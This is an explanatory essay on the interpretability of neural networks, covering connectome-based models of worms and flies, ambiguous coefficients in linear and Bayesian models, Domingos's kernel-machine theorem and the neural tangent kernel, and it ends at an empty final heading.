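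Recent models still don't fully reproduce the worm's measured neural activity from its wiring. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports that the groups of neurons that fire together in a simulation of the wiring differ meaningfully from the groups in the measured signals, although the two data sets don't cover quite the same neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* has more success with a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Without input, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that others have also found in the worm's network.

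### Better predictions for the fruit fly

Researchers have learned much more from wiring in the fruit fly, whose brain is hundreds of times larger. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons with very simple rules. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires on reaching a threshold. The connectome supplied the connections, and a separate prediction of each neuron's transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to. The researchers took all the remaining values from earlier work except one, the strength per synapse.

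When researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. Activating a less familiar class of taste neurons suppressed feeding in the simulation, and experiments with living flies confirmed this effect. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to food.

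Experiments agreed with 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the team could test. That figure is high partly because 106 of the predictions came from one screen in which most cell types have no effect on the feeding tube. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the tube, and 10 did. It predicted that 95 would not, but 4 of those did extend it. The model got 101 of the 106 right, or 95 per cent, but always guessing "no effect" would have got 92 right, or 87 per cent. Shiu and colleagues report 84 per cent accuracy when the screen is excluded. The misses had identifiable causes. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so the model can't represent an inhibitory neuron that works by quieting ongoing activity. It also leaves out the drifting molecules that matter so much in the worm.

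Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined wiring data with training on a task in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their network of the fly's motion-detecting pathways had 45,669 model neurons and 1.5 million connections taken from the wiring data. Because neurons of the same type shared their values, only 734 numbers remained unknown. The team set these by gradient descent, training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without any recordings from flies. They trained 50 such networks, then compared the ten that did best on the task with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening, and the networks' median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. Networks with the true wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted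 this preference well. However, they were poor at predicting which direction of movement a neuron responds to, which depended on the task as well as the wiring.

Researchers learned a good deal about what individual neurons do from the objective and the architecture together, which supports Lillicrap and Kording's advice. But the fly's visual system is a favourable case, because it repeats nearly the same circuit across hundreds of columns and detecting motion requires no knowledge of things like balloons.

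### Same wiring, different activity

The 50 fly networks also show that wiring alone does not determine how a neuron responds. One type of neuron, T4c, responds to upward movement in real flies. The trained networks fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward movement, preferred downward movement, or had no preference. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The first two groups thus had the same wiring and differed in average error by less than half a per cent, although T4c had opposite preferences. When T4c's preference was reversed, so were the responses of two types of neuron that feed into it, one of which should respond to brightening and the other to darkening. A single measurement can identify the correct group, since the networks in which T4c prefers upward movement also have the right preferences for those two inputs. *Pretraining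 of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work with the same conclusion, that one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity and recordings from a few neurons can show which is the real one.

The problem gets worse when an animal's state changes. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes neurons that behave alike in isolation even though their internal properties differ widely. They can respond to the same disturbance in very different and unpredictable ways, even when their connections are held fixed.

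Lappalainen and colleagues tested when wiring is informative on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where they knew the true answer. They pretended to know only which units were connected, and trained a second network with the same connections. When 10 per cent of the possible connections were present, the typical correlation between matching units in the two networks was 0.85. With 80 per cent present, it fell to 0.38, because a densely connected network can do the same task in more ways. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

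In the dense layers of an artificial network such as a language model, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A list of connections therefore only repeats the architecture, and everything those layers learn is in the connection strengths. An animal's connectome reflects both inherited structure and learning, since genes lay down some of the connections and experience changes others.

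### Full access to the weights

Much of the trouble with worms and flies comes from missing measurements. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once; the best figures are about half for the worm and about 80 per cent of the brain for young zebrafish. Mapping the synapses requires killing the animal and slicing its brain, so researchers can't test that brain's responses afterwards. They rarely have both activity and wiring from the same individual. With an artificial network, they know every weight exactly and can run the same input repeatedly, remove any unit and put it back. Lillicrap and Kording say that this makes a trained image classifier far easier to understand than a human brain, though they acknowledge that brains might have helpful features that artificial networks lack, such as strong division into modules.

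The poor predictions from the worm's connectome are little evidence about artificial networks, because researchers have the connection strengths and signs for those networks that the connectome lacks. The microprocessor is a closer comparison because Jonas and Kording had complete access to it. They deliberately worked without a guess about how the chip worked, and they write that a correct guess would have been fairly easy to test. Nanda and colleagues also used lesions on the addition network, but only after the periodic patterns in its weights had suggested which ten combinations of units to remove. Experiments on worms, flies and chips can't show how often researchers can find such a clue in networks that have learned about things in the world, such as balloons, as well as arithmetic.

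## Is a simple model transparent when its features have no names?

A linear model multiplies each feature of its input by a weight, or coefficient, and adds up the results: output = w·x, where w is the list of coefficients and x is the list of features. Few algorithmic forms are simpler, and a linear model has no middle layers where a procedure like the addition network's could develop. It is therefore a good test of how much a simple form helps people who don't know what the features mean.

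### One model, many sets of coefficients

Suppose a courier charges 3 euros per kilogram and 4 euros per kilometre. Then w = (3, 4), a parcel of 1 kilogram going 2 kilometres is x = (1, 2), and the fee is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 euros.

We can treat each list as an arrow on graph paper and turn both arrows 90 degrees anticlockwise, which takes (a, b) to (−b, a). The coefficients become w′ = (−4, 3), the parcel becomes x′ = (−2, 1), and the fee is still (−4) × (−2) + 3 × 1 = 11. Every parcel's fee is unchanged, because w·x depends only on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, and turning both together changes neither. The function is therefore the same, although both coefficients are different and one is now negative.

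Someone who saw only w′ might think that the courier gives a discount for more of the first feature. That is true, but the first feature is now minus the distance. A quarter turn only swaps the features and flips a sign, whereas most other angles mix them:

| Rotation | Coefficients | Features of the parcel | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | 11 |
| 90° anticlockwise | (−4, 3) | (−2, 1) | 11 |
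| 53.1° anticlockwise | (−1.4, 4.8) | (−1, 2) | 11 |
| 53.1° clockwise | (5, 0) | (2.2, 0.4) | 11 |

In the last row the second coefficient is zero, so the fee seems to depend on only one feature, 0.6 × kilograms + 0.8 × kilometres, which has no everyday name. Even the number of features that matter depends on how someone writes the model.

In every row, doubling all the features doubles the fee, and a given change to the features always changes the fee by the same amount, whatever their starting values. You can work out both facts from the algorithmic form, but to work out what the courier charges for, you also need to know what the features measure.

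Researchers work with unnamed features when they fit a linear classifier to a neural network's activations, the values its units produce for a particular input. Such a classifier might take 4,000 activations and return a score for whether a sentence is in French. Its output has a clear meaning, because a person labelled the training sentences as French or not, but nobody chose what the 4,000 inputs mean. If the network next multiplies the activations by a matrix, one could rotate the activations and adjust the matrix to compensate. The network would behave exactly as before, and a classifier rotated to match would give the same scores with different coefficients. Kernel machines, which are linear models in another space, raise the same difficulty.

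This freedom ends wherever the network treats each unit separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero, because a rotation changes which values are negative. Even so, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that neurons and other obvious components often don't match meaningful roles, so researchers look for better ways to divide a network up. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time, chosen from a much longer list. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that the data do not determine which features the autoencoder finds, even if it rebuilds the activations perfectly and uses a fixed number of features at a time.

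A change of coordinates can also make a model readable. The few important frequencies in the addition network stood out only after researchers rewrote the same weights in new coordinates, as sums of waves. The researchers could also name what they found because they knew which number each input symbol stood for.

### When the features do have names

Names are not enough to fix what a coefficient means. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts a person's risk of flu. Vaccination may get a positive or a negative coefficient, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented figures show how this can happen:

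| Flu cases | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 200 of 800 (25%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Younger people | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Everyone | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

With vaccination as the only feature, the best linear model is

risk = 0.14 + 0.07 × vaccinated

With age as a second feature, it is

risk = 0.10 + 0.20 × older − 0.05 × vaccinated

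In the data, vaccinated people get flu more often overall because most of them are older, but less often within each age group. The equation without age and the equation with it both describe the data correctly. "Vaccinated" means the same in both, but its coefficient compares people who are alike in the other features each equation includes.

The difficulty grows with the number of features. As KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) explains, adding a much more predictive feature, such as blood glucose, to a linear model shifts weight to that feature. Another feature that people expect to count in favour of a prediction may then count against it. The article accepts that deep networks may be harder to understand when there are few features, but leaves open whether this still holds for large data sets with thousands or millions of correlated features.

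Lipton accepts that linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but doubts that they always do better on his other two standards. A linear model with a million coefficients may be harder to work through by hand, and so less simulatable, than a compact neural network. A decision tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million endpoints, but a person following a single case through it answers only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests measuring a model's size separately from the work needed for one prediction.

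Linear models can also lose decomposability, because they often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, which usually start from raw or lightly processed data. In earlier work on clinical records, Lipton and colleagues found that linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks, which are designed for sequences, only with features that were hard to interpret. Other engineered features are easy to interpret. Physicists know exactly what a particle's mass means, even though it is calculated with a non-linear formula. A linear model's decomposability therefore depends on whether people understand the features it needs, which varies by subject.

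### Rain, sprinklers and random strings

The same doubt applies to models that look much more like human reasoning. In a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the common view that models based on logic, probability or causality are easier to interpret than neural networks. He started with a well-known Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. In Wentworth's example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

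A numerical example shows what the diagram adds. Suppose that in the current season the chance of rain is 30 per cent and the chance that the sprinkler has run is 20 per cent, independently of rain. The pavement gets wet if and only if at least one of these happens, so the chance that it is wet is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If it is wet, the chance that it rained rises to 0.30 / 0.44, or 68 per cent. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain falls back to 30 per cent, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

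This matches common sense and the diagram looks transparent, but the calculation uses only the arrows and the tables. If the variables are named with random strings, observing G3 raises the probability of G1 from 30 to 68 per cent, and observing G2 as well brings it back to 30. Every step is as easy to follow as before, but a reader could not tell that the model was about weather. Wentworth notes that the same code could describe a model of sleep, in which the season affects room temperature and exercise, both of these affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's productivity.

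The test is old. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programs whose authors gave the parts impressive names. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage from an essay by Melanie Mitchell in which McDermott advises a researcher who has called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* retells another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two names. If someone scrambles the names, nobody can tell whether the program is about happiness, apples or hamburgers. McDermott wanted to know whether the program understood anything, whereas Wentworth is asking whether people understand the program.

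Wentworth grants that a causal diagram is useful for problems other than connecting it to the world, but he thinks that connection is exactly what interpretability is about. On his view, a researcher who finds that a neuron responds reliably to trees, and only to trees, has interpreted it. The equivalent task for a Bayesian network is to find out what a variable tracks without relying on its label. He thinks people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. He even suggests that deep learning's success is lucky in one way, because unlabelled units don't mislead people into thinking they know what the parts mean.

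Correct labels are still very useful. Lipton describes a model that predicted the chance of dying from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have treated them less aggressively. A doctor can see that something is wrong with "asthma lowers the risk". If the feature were called "G1073" instead, the calculation would be the same, but the doctor could not compare it with medical knowledge to spot the problem.

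### Five against five thousand

Steven Byrnes agreed with much of this, but in a review comment on the post he objected that its title was too strong. Suppose a neural network needs N unlabelled parameters for some task and a probabilistic program needs only M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, it may still technically be easier, but people can't interpret either model. The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, so interpretability depends on whether the smaller model is small enough for a person to understand. Byrnes proposed a weaker title, that such systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". He thinks comparing a network with today's probabilistic programs misleads people, because those programs typically have a handful of meaningful parameters, while one with human-level abilities would have billions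 of unlabelled nodes.

Another commenter doubted that M would usually be much smaller than N, arguing that flexible probabilistic models need about as many parameters as neural networks. In the commenter's view, they need far fewer only when people already understand the process, as in many physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned from them.

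Byrnes returned to the subject in 2024, in his discussion with Mayer. *Goal* records Mayer's objection that Wentworth's individual statements are true but the conclusion they imply is "totally wrong". Mayer's example is modular addition, which a network does with waves. Even a readable Python version of that method would be harder for a person to understand than the obvious one-line program. Byrnes answered that the one-line program has no unlabelled parameters, which would be impossible for any realistic task. He suggested comparing an image classifier of 100 million weights with one made of 5 million lines of Python containing a million nonsense variable names. He thinks the Python version would be easier to understand, but not by much.

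Mayer's example shows that for some tasks a network's solution is needlessly hard to read, but it doesn't help with tasks for which nobody has a short program. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that trained matrices are hard to interpret because of the domain they learned about, not because they are matrices. This agrees with Lillicrap and Kording's view that a description of a complicated world has to be long. But the addition network is an exception, because its domain was simple and its weights were still hard to decode.

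Knowing the structure of a large model is also useful even when its variables are unlabelled. Byrnes had imagined a learned data structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". In *Goal*, Mayer replies that this would be a lot of progress, since people don't know even the internal structures of today's networks. If researchers discovered that a language model was carrying out a known method of inference on a huge Bayesian network, they would regard it as a major result. Anyone who builds a Bayesian network knows this about it from the start. This partly answers Wentworth, because researchers who know which entries depend on which know where to look, though not what the entries are about.

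### Labels with an instrument behind them

In a hand-built system, the value of "season" might come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on a valve. Renaming both variables would not change those sources, so an engineer could trace them and restore the names. Wentworth's test is much harder to pass for variables that a system learns for itself, because no instrument directly supplies their values. In a network trained to be accurate overall, an internal value that seems to represent the sprinkler may also depend on other evidence that the sprinkler is running. That could make the network more reliable when the sensor breaks, but it also makes the value harder to describe.

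Hand-written labels can be wrong too. In long programs, variables often stop meaning what their names suggest, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. Wentworth treats this as an extension of his own argument, but in the discussion of his post he accepted that the problem is much more severe in a learned system of the same size. This means that models are easier to interpret when people wrote them, whether or not they use probability. His defence was that the comparison is unfair, because nobody can write by hand a model that does what deep networks do. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, gives a reason to agree. Even the plain fact that tyres are usually black has exceptions, since some are other colours and black ones stop looking black when muddy. Source code that included all such facts would be too long and complicated to understand.

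Part of the disagreement is about the word "interpretable". Imagine a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is easy to interpret in the sense that its programmer can predict it will miss bare trees in winter. By Wentworth's standard, it isn't interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't reliably track trees. But anyone who reads the code can replace the label "tree" with the correct label, "green". A reader can therefore do what Wentworth asks by following the calculation, because the code is short and its input, the colour of a pixel, already has a known meaning.

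### Learned programs that people can read

Wentworth's comparison also leaves out systems that can only learn things in a readable form. Program synthesis, for example, is an automatic search for a program that fits some data, using building blocks and combination rules that people choose. In a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues, the blocks describe patterns over time, such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. If the search finds a program that models a shop's monthly sales as a trend plus a 12-month cycle, people can read this directly from the program. Lake and colleagues did something similar in 2015 with programs that generate handwritten characters.

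Replacing names with random strings does much less damage here. If someone renames the cycle block G1073, its definition still shows that it repeats. A reader can often work out a variable's mathematical role from the model itself, as with the cosines in the addition network, but not what the variable refers to in the world. With all its names scrambled, the shop's model would still contain a cycle of 12 steps, but nobody could tell whether it described sales or rainfall.

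It is unclear whether this readability would last in a much larger system. Handwriting needs only a small set of blocks, while a general model of the world would have to cover tyres, etiquette about clothes, and a mathematician's sense of which inequality to try on a problem. Supporters of program synthesis hope that language models can suggest names for the parts of a learned program, as they already do for code with scrambled names. Each name would still need checking, which is the task Wentworth described. Supporters also point to game engines, film-rendering software and epidemic simulators, which are useful, largely readable and too big for any one person to know completely. But people wrote those programs piece by piece and knew what each piece was for, and program synthesis cannot yet produce anything comparable.

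A simple form therefore helps most when a model has few parts and something outside the model fixes what they mean. Credit scoring comes close to this. According to Lipton, the American company FICO uses logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason. The features include a borrower's debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts, all taken from records that a person can check. Borrowers can understand such a model well enough to improve their own scores, for example by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same amount. This lowers their debt ratio without making them any better able to repay. The name "debt ratio" is still accurate, but the feature now predicts repayment less reliably, and a lender could not learn that from the name or the coefficient.

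## What does rewriting a neural network as a kernel machine reveal?

In a linear model, each coefficient belongs to a feature and is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the feature measures. In a kernel machine, each coefficient belongs to a training example instead, which a person can at least look up. Mathematicians have shown that trained neural networks can be rewritten as kernel machines under certain conditions, and some researchers have hoped this would make the networks easier to understand.

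### Coefficients for examples

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. It must give the same number in either order, and it must equal the dot product of two lists of features, one computed from each input. A kernel machine compares a new input x with the stored training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, then adds up the similarities with a coefficient for each example:

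prediction = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + constant

The simplest kernel is the dot product of the inputs themselves. Suppose there are two training points, a = (1, 0) with target 1 and b = (1, 1) with target 3, and the constant is zero. The dot products are a·a = 1, a·b = 1 and b·b = 2, so a machine that fits both targets must satisfy

c_a + c_b = 1

c_a + 2c_b = 3

which gives c_a = −1 and c_b = 2. The new point (0, 1) has a dot product of 0 with a and 1 with b, so the prediction is −1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

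We can also multiply each training point by its coefficient and add the results: −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 2). These are the weights of an ordinary linear model, and (1, 2)·(0, 1) is again 2. The two forms describe the same function, and neither shows whether the inputs are kilograms and kilometres or ages and incomes.

One advantage of the kernel form is that its coefficients stay at −1 and 2 when all the points are rotated. Rotation changes the weights, as it did the courier's prices, but it doesn't change the dot products. The coefficients also show which examples push a prediction up or down. If the examples are photographs, a person can look at the ones that mattered most, provided that the kernel's measure of similarity makes sense to them. The dot product is easy to understand as a measure of similarity, but a neural network's kernel is much harder.

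### Domingos's theorem

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived such a form for any model whose output changes smoothly with its weights. He assumed that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, so that the weights w move continuously downhill on the loss L:

dw/dt = −∇L

Let ∇y(x) be the list of rates at which the output for input x would change with each weight. By the chain rule, the output for x changes during training at the rate ∇y(x)·dw/dt. The loss is a sum over training examples, so its gradient is the sum of L′ᵢ∇y(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is how fast the loss rises with the output for example i. (If the loss is half the squared error, L′ᵢ is simply the output minus the target.) Substituting gives

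dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ)

The dot product on the right is the tangent kernel. It is large when the weight changes that raise the output for xᵢ also raise the output for x. Adding up the changes over the whole of training, from the initial model y₀, gives

y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) dt

Domingos calls the integral of the tangent kernel alone the path kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) dt. Multiplying and dividing each term by it produces the familiar form:

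y(x) = y₀(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is minus the average of L′ᵢ over training, with more weight on the moments when the tangent kernel was large.

The gradient of a linear model w·x with respect to w is x, so its tangent kernel is the dot product throughout training. If training on a and b starts from zero weights, the integral of −L′ is −1 for a and 2 for b, the same numbers as before. The integral for a is negative because fitting b pushes the output for a above its target for most of training.

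Domingos argued that the result makes deep networks much more interpretable, because their weights are a superposition of the training examples, each represented by its gradient. He also doubted that deep learning discovers new representations of data, since it relies on features that people fixed beforehand, "namely the gradients of a predefined function".

A model with one weight shows what is wrong with the second conclusion. Let y = w·x₁ + w²·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now the two parts of an input. The gradient with respect to w is x₁ + 2w·x₂. If training moves w from 0 to 0.5, this feature changes from x₁ to x₁ + x₂. People chose the formula, but training determined the feature it produces. The first conclusion has a related problem. A researcher who wants to find out which training examples a network treats as similar to a new one needs the network's gradients throughout training, and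 these depend on the weights the researcher hoped to interpret.

### One example, two coefficients

The same small model shows why critics deny that the theorem yields a true kernel machine. Start with w = 0, train on the single example (1, 0) with target 1, using half the squared error, and stop when w reaches 0.5. The path kernel and the predictions then work out as follows:

| New input | Prediction | Path kernel with the training example | Coefficient |
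|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.72 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.386 | 0.65 |

Although there was only one training example and one run, the example's coefficient depends on the query input. In an ordinary kernel machine, it would be a fixed number. Domingos acknowledges this difference in a remark after the theorem, but it weakens the result considerably. If coefficients may vary with the query, even one training example is enough to write almost any function in this form, by dividing the function by the kernel and using the result as the coefficient. Domingos's coefficients come from the training run, so they aren't arbitrary, but much of the established theory of kernel machines assumes fixed coefficients.

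He also offers a version in which every coefficient is −1 and the errors L′ᵢ are inside the kernel. That function is generally not symmetric, because it includes the error on only one of its two inputs, so it isn't a kernel either. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the varying coefficients difficult to interpret and point out that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. They extend the theorem to steps of ordinary size, with an error that grows with the squares of the step sizes. In their experiments, the kernel helped to explain a network's predictions on simple, low-dimensional tasks. They could interpret less on a harder task, judging whether flat shapes are connected.

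Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, later found an exact version with fixed coefficients, for finite networks and finite steps. They prove that a trained model equals a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the rate of change of the loss with respect to the model's output stays constant throughout training. For classifiers, they meet this condition by treating the final calculation, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss on an example is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its rate of change with respect to that log-probability is always −1. The errors still shrink during training, but this change now appears in the kernel instead of the coefficients.

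The exact version has two further conditions. Before training, the network must give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The kernel must also keep a training point's gradient fixed during each step, as gradient descent does, but average a new point's gradient along the step.

This answers the objection about coefficients, but it does not make the network easier to read, because calculating the kernel requires the weights from every step of training. The equation also has the same form whether a network has memorised its examples or found a general method, as the addition network did.

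### Infinitely wide networks

There is one case in which people can write down the kernel before training begins. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks whose layers grow wider without limit. For a network f with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

This is the same dot product of gradients that Domingos later integrated over training. In a network of ordinary width, it depends on the random starting weights and changes as the weights change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, the kernel depends only on the number of layers, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights, and stays constant throughout training. Their proof covers fully connected networks with a smooth activation function, starting weights drawn from a normal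 distribution, and a factor of 1/√n on the connections from a layer of n units. Like Domingos, they assume that training follows a continuous path.

If the loss is the squared error, the trained network is a kernel machine in the strict sense, apart from a term left over from its random starting function. Its coefficients, like −1 and 2 above, are found by solving equations made from the kernel values and the targets. Experiments by Jacot and colleagues agreed with the theory. After 200 training steps, the kernel had hardly changed in a network with 10,000 units per layer but had visibly grown in one with 500.

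The kernel also determines what such a network learns first. The kernel values for a and b form a square table with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying this table by one of its eigenvectors, a list with one number per example, gives the same list scaled by a factor called the eigenvalue. The table has the eigenvectors (0.53, 0.85), with eigenvalue 2.62, and (0.85, −0.53), with eigenvalue 0.38. An error with the first pattern shrinks about seven times as fast as one with the second. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the term "spectral bias" for this tendency to learn patterns with larger eigenvalues first.

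So in this limit, someone who knows only the training recipe can work out what function the network will learn, apart from the effect of its random initial weights. But the units inside the network hardly change during training. Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 units, each connected to the output by a weight of about 0.01. If every unit moves in the helpful direction, each has to change by only about 0.01 to change the output by 1, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Each unit has to change even less in a wider layer. With a million units, the weights are about 0.001, and a change of about 0.001 in each unit has the same effect on the output.

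Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that in this limit the similarities between inputs, as measured by the hidden units, stay at their random starting values. Pretraining such a network on one task gives no advantage over an untrained network on another task, whether one then trains only a new final layer or retrains all the layers. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for networks trained with adaptive methods, which adjust the step size for each weight.

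Whether a very wide network learns features depends on how its weights and learning rate scale with width. Yang and Hu studied a family of such scalings and showed that every stable, non-trivial one leads to a limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The usual scaling leads to a fixed kernel, and they propose a modified one that lets the features change. They tried it on Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. American cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit, whereas their positions were essentially random in the NTK limit.

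### An argument about features

The online post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* used Yang and Hu's result to argue that the NTK leaves out something central to deep learning. If the units don't change, any unit that detects cars must already exist by chance before training, which is extremely unlikely. The post also took the practical success of pretraining as a sign that real networks work differently.

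John Wentworth disagreed in the comments. At first he suspected a gap in the mathematics, because he expected units in the middle of a network to change for the same reason the output does. The author replied with the scaling argument above and added that it holds after any number of steps. Wentworth accepted this but questioned the interpretation, arguing that researchers often find features in combinations of units, and that many tiny changes can add up to a large one in the right combination.

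He was right, and the author conceded that some combinations do change, including the output itself. But the author expected almost all the others to stay the same and suspected, without proof, that the ones that change are those tied to the output's own gradients. Yang and Hu's theorem is more decisive on the practical question, because it shows that pretraining gives a new final layer no advantage in this limit, even though that layer can use any combination of the hidden units.

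Wentworth also argued that pretraining could help by giving a network a better starting point. The author accepted a weak form of this, in which knowledge about eyes would carry over only if eyes related to the answer in the same way in both tasks. Flipping the sign of the second task's targets would make the pretraining harmful. Wentworth had found one study of transfer with these kernels. The author read it and reported that the researchers trained the network in the ordinary way before calculating its kernel, because they found that this helped the network learn good representations.

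Wentworth's remaining reason to doubt that features matter so much was that kernels, which lack them, often predict almost as well as networks. The author answered with a study in which the gap was 0.5 per cent on MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 per cent on CIFAR (small colour photographs) and 18 per cent on a subset of ImageNet. Wentworth said this moved him "moderately" towards the author's view.

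### What the accuracy gaps measured

Those figures match Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*. They compared two well-known image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, with linearised copies. A linearised copy keeps the gradients from the random starting weights as its fixed features and learns only how to combine them. The gaps that the author quoted come from networks that the researchers had made much wider than usual:

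| Width | Network and images | Linearised | Ordinary training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | LeNet on MNIST | 93.2% | 99.2% | 6.0 |
| Normal | LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 42.3% | 62.5% | 20.2 |
| Normal | AlexNet on the ImageNet subset | 35.2% | 53.8% | 18.6 |
| 60 times normal | LeNet on MNIST | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |
| 60 times normal | LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 78.8% | 13.2 |
| 4 times normal | AlexNet on the ImageNet subset | 39.2% | 57.0% | 17.8 |

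At normal widths, the fixed features do much worse than the quoted figures suggest. On MNIST, the linearised LeNet is about as accurate as logistic regression on the raw pixels. But the normal-width results also weaken the paper's claim that the gap grows with the difficulty of the task, because the gap is larger on CIFAR-10 than on the ImageNet subset. That subset has ten classes of snake and only 500 test images, and each result comes from a single run.

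Some of the gap may have causes other than features. The linearised networks also failed to fit their training data, reaching only 42.9 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 at normal width and 54.7 per cent on the snakes. Samarin and colleagues suspect that the gradients of different examples overlap too much for training to separate the examples well, but they still consider feature learning the main reason for the gap. In earlier CIFAR-10 results that they collected, the gap ranges from 6.2 to 34.3 points depending on the architecture and the method, so no single figure measures what features contribute. Ordinary training still does better in all of these comparisons, which supports the author's side of the argument.

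### An attempt to predict generalisation

A fixed kernel might still help people predict what a network will do on new inputs. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post from a research programme mentored by Wentworth, starts with an agent trained to fetch a coin in a game. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent might have learned to go to the coin or to go to the end. Both fit the training data, so which one the agent learns depends on its network's inductive biases.

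The post treats the NTK as a precise statement of that preference. Without using any labels, the kernel assigns a probability to every possible set of labels for the training and test inputs together. One can then fix the known training labels and find which of several candidates for the test labels is most probable. Sets of labels are more probable when they resemble eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. For inputs spaced evenly along a line, these eigenvectors were mostly sine waves.

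The post's verdict on whether this helps with alignment is "Unfortunately, not too much". Nobody knows how to use sine waves to express a question such as whether a network is deceptive. The post suggests that researchers could still use the kernel to answer simpler questions, such as whether a network will treat a lion in the snow as more like a husky in the snow or a lion in grass.

A small test in the post's comments went badly. A co-author had trained a three-layer network on five points, and the curve it learned had two unexpected bumps. For the first bump, the kernel correctly favoured a higher value than a straight line would give, but it kept favouring higher values up to about 3, and the trained network had no such spike. For the second, it favoured a value on the wrong side. The co-author was "deeply confused" and suspected a mistake in the code or in their understanding of the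 theory. The result is therefore poor evidence against the NTK, but it leaves the post without a successful prediction of this kind.

Another exchange there was about whether a theory of generalisation has to explain features. One of the post's authors thought it didn't, because a rule that made the same predictions as a network would be useful even if none of its parts corresponded to the network's units. This is reasonable for someone who wants to predict outputs. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what a unit has come to represent, because the eigenvectors in the post depend on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels, so they would be the same whatever the network was learning to do.

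### A kernel measured after training

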